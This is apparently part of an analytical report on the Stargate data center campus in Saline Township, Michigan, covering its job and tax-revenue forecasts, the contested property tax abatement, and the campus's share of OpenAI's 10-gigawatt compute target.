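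No known agreement commits any company to these numbers. Jobs do not appear in the reported terms of the consent judgment or in the MPSC's conditions for the electricity contracts. The township did add a "clawback" to the local tax abatement. According to Bridge Michigan's *Massive data center wins local tax break* (2026), it lets the township collect the abated taxes later if the developer does not complete the project or if the campus does not operate for the full 12 years of the abatement. A campus that ran for 12 years with 100 employees would apparently meet both conditions.

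The promise of union construction jobs is firmer, because a project labor agreement covers 14 skilled-trade unions. On 1 June 2026 the companies reported more than 700 tradespeople at work, 28 percent of the 2,500 jobs they expect the project to create "during construction". This does not contradict the forecast, because the 2,500 could count everyone who works there at some point, not the number present on any one day. The companies also reported that workers had logged over 300,000 hours by then, equal to about 144 people working full time for a year.

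Independent evidence gives some reason for caution about the permanent jobs. Axios' *Michigan passes tax breaks to attract data center jobs* (2025) describes data centers as creating few permanent jobs. Michigan's closest precedent is a data center in the west of the state run by Switch, which received its own tax breaks. Switch missed its first deadline for the jobs it had promised in a written agreement, and state officials amended the agreement instead of penalizing the company. Bridge Michigan reported that Switch has since met the goals.

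### State exemptions and the local abatement

The campus can benefit from tax breaks at two levels. Michigan exempts qualifying data centers from sales tax and from use tax, which mainly applies when a buyer hasn't paid Michigan sales tax on goods bought elsewhere. Governor Gretchen Whitmer signed the two laws that created these exemptions between December 2024 and April 2025. At Michigan's 6 percent rate, the exemption would save about $1.6 billion on $27 billion of equipment if all of it qualifies. Oracle would save more each time it replaced the chips.

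The local property tax abatement is based on a state law, *Plant Rehabilitation and Industrial Development Districts* (Michigan Legislature, 1974), which lets a local government create an industrial development district and exempt facilities there from ordinary property tax. The owner pays a separate, lower tax instead. The local government sets a term of one to 12 years, but the State Tax Commission must approve the exemption before it takes effect (City of Grand Haven, 2015). The consent judgment required Saline Township to approve a 50 percent abatement for 12 years, the longest term the law allows.

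The project was valued at $4.8 billion at the time of the judgment, but Oracle based its tax abatement request on a value of $43 billion. The township board put off its vote on 8 July 2026 after residents packed the meeting, according to *Saline Township board delays vote on Oracle tax abatement* (Lee, 2026). The board had until 16 July to decide on the request, which appeared to be for the largest local abatement in Michigan's history (Gardner, 2026, *As data centers grow in Michigan, officials ask*).

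On 14 July, after nearly two hours of public comment, the board approved the abatement but applied it to only $4.8 billion of the project's value. Bridge Michigan reported that the campus would owe about $294 million a year in tax at the full valuation, and that the abatement Oracle wanted would cut that by $147 million. The amounts below for the capped abatement assume that the tax rises in proportion to the value.

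| Annual average over 12 years | Abatement on $43 billion | Abatement on $4.8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Tax due without an abatement | $294 million | $294 million |
| Tax abated | $147 million | $16 million |
| Tax paid | $147 million | $278 million |
| Total abated over 12 years | $1.8 billion | $0.2 billion |

The cap would have brought in about $131 million more each year, but it lasted three days. A Related Digital spokesperson called the vote inconsistent with the township's obligations under the consent judgment. The township's attorney then warned the board that the cap violated the judgment and exposed the township to damages and legal costs, Planet Detroit (2026) reported. On 17 July the board voted 5 to 0 to remove the cap, restoring the $43 billion basis (Meerschaert, 2026, *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle*), but the clawback remained.

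### The objection before the State Tax Commission

Kathryn Haushalter, the resident who had tried to reopen the lawsuit, and her attorney, Ellis Boal, asked the commission on 12 August to reject the abatement. They argue that the township never validly created the industrial development district. The law requires a public hearing first, and the township scheduled one for 10 September 2025, the evening the board refused the rezoning. After that vote, the township's attorney, Fred Lucas, told the board that it no longer needed the hearing. Boal says the board never held the hearing before it created the district on 15 October.

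Boal also argues that the township can no longer correct the mistake. A company must apply within six months of starting construction, and Oracle's application gives 6 February 2026 as the start date, according to Michigan Advance's *In bid to stop Saline Data Center tax break* (2026). If so, the deadline for a new application passed six days before the objection. Michael Homier, a lawyer assisting the township, declined to comment because he had not received the letter. News outlets do not appear to have reported a decision by the commission.

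The objection appears to raise a serious procedural question. But Boal notes in the letter that the consent judgment required the township to hold the hearing and establish the district. If the commission rejected the abatement for lack of a hearing, the developer could argue that the township had broken the judgment.

### The tax revenue forecast

The companies' forecasts of tax revenue grew even faster than their valuation of the campus. Related Digital first estimated that the campus would quadruple the township's property tax revenue, from about $754,000 a year to about $3 million (Saline Summit's *Saline Township Major Data Center Project to Proceed*). In December 2025 Pitcock forecast at least $1.6 million a year for the township and $8 million for area schools. By June 2026 the companies expected the campus to generate an average of "well north of $150 million per year for the better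 part of two decades". They wrote that the township would receive almost half, or about $500,000 per resident over the lease term.

The June numbers are consistent with each other. The township had 2,277 residents at the 2020 census, so $500,000 per resident comes to $1.14 billion. Half of $150 million a year is $75 million, which would add up to $1.14 billion in about 15 years.

The figure given for the township's share, however, does not match the township's own documents, which Bridge Michigan obtained. Of the $147 million the campus would pay each year with the abatement, state and local education would get $105 million and Washtenaw County $27 million. That leaves $15 million, about 10 percent of the total, for the township and any other local bodies. Pitcock's earlier forecast of $1.6 million implies a similar amount if he based it on the $4.8 billion valuation, since the equivalent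 at $43 billion is about $14 million.

At $15 million a year, the township would receive at most about $6,600 per resident annually, or about $100,000 over 15 years. The companies' figure is five times as high. They may have counted money for Saline's schools as a benefit to the township, but the school district also serves people outside it. Either way, the money goes to public bodies, not to residents.

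The June release does not mention the abatement, but the forecast probably accounts for it. Without the abatement, the campus would owe about $294 million a year, and the companies would have little reason to advertise a number near $150 million. With it, the campus would pay $147 million a year for 12 years and more after that, which fits an average "well north of" $150 million.

### The arguments over the tax breaks

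Even the lower estimate, an extra $15 million a year, would be about 20 times what the township collected in property tax before the project. Whitmer said in June that companies investing in Michigan would "pay their own way" and fulfill their commitment to good jobs. Tom Hammond, by then the township supervisor, defended the abatement mainly on legal grounds. Before the 14 July vote, he said that denying it and stopping the development would violate the court order. Some residents agreed that complying with the judgment should come first.

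Others felt betrayed when the board removed the cap. Tim Bruneau had already told the board on 8 July that "billionaires and greedy politicians" would keep asking for more and would sue when they did not get it, Michigan Public reported. Gardner reports the broader objection that Michigan created local abatements for manufacturers that employ many people. Divided among the 450 on-site jobs, the abatement costs about $327,000 per job per year. Including the 1,500 county jobs lowers this to about $75,000, but those jobs are much less certain. Most of the cost falls outside the township's budget. If the abatement reduces every share of the tax revenue equally, education would lose about $105 million a year and the county $27 million.

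In December 2025, state representatives Jim DeSana, a Republican, and Dylan Wegela, a Democrat, announced bills to repeal the state exemptions. Bridge Michigan (2025) reported that developers had by then proposed at least 15 very large data centers in Michigan since the state created the exemptions. Supporters can cite those proposals as evidence that the exemptions attract data centers, although the developer of the Saline campus named the transmission lines as the site's most important feature.

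It is harder to argue that the larger local abatement attracted the project, because the financing had closed and construction was well under way when the board voted in July 2026. The extra $131 million a year was probably not needed to get the campus built. The township granted the abatement because its attorney believed the settlement left no choice.

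## The site's share of Stargate's 10-gigawatt target

The campus's contracted facility power of 1,383 MW is 13.8 percent of Stargate's 10-gigawatt (GW) commitment. Its estimated IT power, which excludes cooling and lighting, is 988 MW, or 9.9 percent. OpenAI did not specify in its announcements whether the 10 GW refers to facility power or IT power. Oracle values the campus at $43 billion, which is 8.6 percent of Stargate's $500 billion commitment.

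### How the total passed 8 gigawatts

OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced the 10-gigawatt commitment at the White House in January 2025, then reviewed more than 300 site proposals from over 30 states. OpenAI raised its stated totals in steps.

| Date | Announcement | Capacity | Investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | The commitment | 10 GW target | $500 billion |
| July 2025 | Agreement with Oracle | Up to 4.5 GW of additional capacity | Over $300 billion in five years |
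| 23 September 2025 | Five new sites | Nearly 7 GW planned in total | Over $400 billion in three years |
| 30 October 2025 | Michigan | Over 8 GW planned in total | Over $450 billion in three years |
| 29 April 2026 | Target passed | Over 10 GW secured in total | Not stated |

Michigan raised the stated investment by roughly $50 billion, which is reasonably close to Oracle's later valuation of the campus.

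The capacity figures are harder to reconcile. OpenAI (2025) announced five sites in September. Oracle is responsible for three, in Shackelford County, Texas; Doña Ana County, New Mexico; and a Midwestern location that turned out to be Port Washington, Wisconsin. SoftBank is responsible for the other two, in Milam County, Texas, and Lordstown, Ohio. OpenAI attributed over 5.5 GW to the Oracle sites and 1.5 GW to the SoftBank sites, which adds up to more than 7 GW. But OpenAI gave the total as "nearly 7", even though that total also included projects with the cloud company CoreWeave.

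OpenAI also left unclear whether the 5.5 GW included the program's first campus, in Abilene, Texas. In a fact sheet dated the same day, Oracle (2025) included the three new sites, the Abilene campus and a possible 600 MW expansion nearby in the 5.5 GW. Subtracting Abilene's 1.2 GW leaves about 4.3 GW, so the September sites had nearly filled the 4.5 GW agreement before the Michigan campus was added.

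### Michigan's place in the Oracle agreement

OpenAI nevertheless presented Michigan as part of the same 4.5 GW agreement. The best available check is Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026), an April survey of the seven US sites OpenAI had announced by October 2025. The table below combines the survey's facility power figures with IT power figures from developers and Epoch AI's site pages. For Doña Ana County, Port Washington and Lordstown, IT power is facility power divided by Epoch AI's default ratio of 1.4.

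| Site | Partner | Facility power (GW) | IT power (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle, outside the 4.5 GW | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | Oracle, within the 4.5 GW | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | Oracle, within the 4.5 GW | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Oracle, within the 4.5 GW | 1.3 | 0.9 |
| Saline Township, Michigan | Oracle, within the 4.5 GW | 1.4 | 1.0 |
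| Milam County, Texas | SoftBank | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | Under 0.3 | Under 0.2 |
| Total | | 9.3 to 9.6 | 6.6 to 6.8 |

The four campuses within the agreement total 6.9 GW of facility power, far above the agreement's 4.5 GW, but only about 4.9 GW of IT power. The 4.5 GW figure therefore probably refers to IT power, and Michigan provides about a fifth of it.

The Michigan campus may also have replaced the planned expansion at Abilene. In March 2026, Bloomberg and Reuters reported that Oracle and OpenAI had dropped the expansion after long financing negotiations and a change in OpenAI's needs. Oracle called reports about Abilene "false and incorrect", according to Tom's Hardware's *Oracle hits back at Stargate data center cancellation reports* (2026). But Oracle's reply was about the existing campus and the 4.5 GW agreement, for which it said it had finished leasing sites.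 A Bloomberg reporter then clarified that the expansion lease was not going ahead but the agreement was on track, with new projects "including a site near Detroit". Reuters' sources said other Stargate campuses would supply the expansion's 600 MW.

### Facility power and IT power in one total

Not all developers report the same measure of power. Vantage, which is building the Shackelford County campus, gives its size as 1.4 GW of IT power, while the Saline contracts are for 1.4 GW of facility power. Despite the matching figures, Shackelford County is more than 40 percent larger by either measure.

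OpenAI probably reached its October total of "over 8 GW" by adding IT power at some sites to facility power at others. The figure falls between the IT and facility totals for the same seven sites. OpenAI was then still counting the 600 MW Abilene expansion, which Epoch AI left out of its April survey. Including the expansion would raise the IT total to 7.4 GW at most and the facility total to at least 9.9 GW, neither of which matches OpenAI's figure. Changes to the plans for other sites between October and April could also explain the mismatch.

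The size of the October increase suggests that Michigan was one of the sites OpenAI counted by facility power, since adding 1,383 MW to "nearly 7 GW" is enough to reach 8 GW but adding 988 MW is not. OpenAI put the Abilene expansion at 600 MW, but Epoch AI wrote that OpenAI had planned to take the site from 1.2 to 2.1 GW, an increase of 900 MW. The difference is about what one would expect if the 600 MW figure is IT power.

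Neither measure accounts for chip efficiency. Epoch AI projects that the Saline campus will have nearly three times Abilene's computing capacity with only 20 percent more IT power, because Oracle would fill it with newer chips. Measured in H100-equivalents, Saline has about 16 percent of the seven sites' projected computing capacity, slightly more than its 15 percent share of their facility power.

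### How much is operating

OpenAI's 2025 totals covered planned capacity, while its April 2026 total covered secured capacity, meaning capacity under contract. A company can announce capacity long before signing a contract for it, and may sign years before the computers run. Fortune's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank expand Stargate with five new AI data centers* (2025) reported a promise to "reach" 10 GW by the end of 2025. OpenAI's stated aim was to secure 10 GW by then, which could be met by signing contracts before the data centers were built.

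Secured capacity may still lack a power supply. Oracle said in March 2026 that it had leased the full 4.5 GW, but the Shackelford County campus's gas plant then had a permit for only 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. Texas issued a permit for 2,582 MW on 19 November, according to Thomas (2026) in the Cleanview newsletter. The Michigan campus was further along in securing power because regulators had approved its electricity contracts in December 2025, although that approval is under appeal.

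Of the seven sites, only Abilene is known to be operating. In its original survey of 17 April 2026, Epoch AI estimated Abilene's operating capacity at 0.6 GW of facility power, because four of the eight buildings appeared to be running. Five days later, Oracle wrote that 200 MW was operational. Epoch AI took this to mean IT power and cut its estimate to 0.3 GW. The third and fourth buildings had looked complete from above but were not yet fully operational.

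Abilene has grown quickly since then. Oracle's co-chief executive Clay Magouyrk said on 10 September that the company had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of IT power, or about 0.9 GW of facility power. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the last two have been running since 1 November, which would bring the campus to 824 MW of IT power and 1.2 GW of facility power. It extrapolates that date from how long an earlier building took. On 20 November, Oracle said only that the campus was "nearly complete", so 618 MW is the latest confirmed figure.

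No capacity is operating at Saline yet. The first computing building is fully enclosed, and crews are installing and testing its main electrical systems, according to Oracle's *AI Data Centers*. The first Abilene building took about 16 months from land clearing to full operation. At the same pace, the first Saline building would be fully operational in April 2027, but it may take longer to fit out because each Saline building has about three times the IT power of one at Abilene.

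The seven sites together have 0.6 to 0.8 GW of IT power in operation, or 0.9 to 1.2 GW of facility power. OpenAI uses more than this, because it also buys capacity from other cloud companies.

### How OpenAI passed 10 gigawatts

OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, published on 29 April 2026, said the company had committed to securing 10 GW in the United States by 2029, had already surpassed that, and had added more than 3 GW in the previous 90 days. OpenAI did not list the sites or contracts counted, or say whether the figure was facility or IT power.

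Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) describes the 10 GW as signed contracts. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* reports that 2 GW of the capacity added in those 90 days came from Amazon. Amazon was not one of the three companies that made the January 2025 commitment, and it owns none of the seven sites in Epoch AI's survey.

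Bloomberg observed that Stargate had changed from a $500 billion venture among OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank into a "catchall brand" for all of OpenAI's data center plans. The change was gradual, since OpenAI had already counted CoreWeave projects in September 2025, but it makes the April total a poor measure of progress on the original venture. Without Amazon's 2 GW, OpenAI would have reached 10 GW only if its total was at least 12 GW. OpenAI also did not mention the $500 billion in its April statement, so the statement is no evidence that the investment half of the commitment has been met.

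By these figures, OpenAI also appears to have had less capacity under contract in 2025 than its planned totals suggested. If the April total was only slightly above 10 GW, OpenAI had secured about 7 GW by late January, compared with the "over 8 GW" it had planned in October. It would then have missed its aim of securing all 10 GW by the end of 2025.

### Whether Michigan put the program ahead of schedule

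OpenAI said in October that Michigan was "keeping us ahead of schedule", though it had already claimed to be ahead in September. Stargate's planned capacity in September was about 3 GW short of the 10 GW target, and Michigan's 1.4 GW covered nearly half of that gap.

The Michigan campus matters less to the April milestone. Given Oracle's leases, OpenAI very likely counted the campus, and the total might have fallen just short of 10 GW without it. But Amazon contributed more, and OpenAI reached the milestone about three years early only in terms of signed contracts.

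It is too early to say whether construction is ahead of schedule. Epoch AI expects Michigan and four of the other sites to be complete in the fourth quarter of 2028. Together with Abilene, these original sites would have 9.3 GW of facility power by 2029, close to the 10 GW target, but only 7.9 GW without Michigan. The completion dates are uncertain. Michigan's date is a contract deadline, and Milam County's is Epoch AI's estimate in *OpenAI Stargate Milam*, based on the typical building time for a 1 GW data center plus a margin for delay.

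Oracle has twice rejected concerns about delays at its OpenAI sites. In *Oracle denies delays in OpenAI data center construction*, the company said there had been none at any site "required to meet our contractual commitments", which does not rule out delays elsewhere. On a call in September 2026, analysts asked about New Mexico, where Oracle was seeking an air permit, and Wisconsin, where it was working with regulators on the grid supply. According to 龙 in *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese report on the call, Magouyrk replied that construction was going well and that neither site would affect Oracle's forecasts for the current financial year. That year ends in May 2027, so his answer about the forecasts is weak evidence about completion in 2028.

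### Michigan's share after the 2026 deals

Two projects announced in the summer of 2026 made Michigan a much smaller part of OpenAI's plans. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community* said in July that the company was contracting for 3.2 GW of power for a data center in Georgia. In August, OpenAI (2026) announced a 20-year lease for about 8 GW of IT power in Pike County, Ohio, roughly eight times the Michigan site's. *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) uses the 10 GW figure in its headline because the project includes at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure.

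Adding these projects to the 10 GW from April gives more than 21 GW, again in mixed units. With all the figures in a single measure, Michigan's share is 5 or 6 percent, less than half its share of the original target.

However, most of the new capacity is many years away. Georgia Power is to deliver the 3.2 GW in phases between 2028 and 2032. The Ohio project also runs through 2032 and depends on permits, financing and new power plants. OpenAI expects the first 800 MW there in 2028. The Saline campus is due to reach full load by the end of that year.
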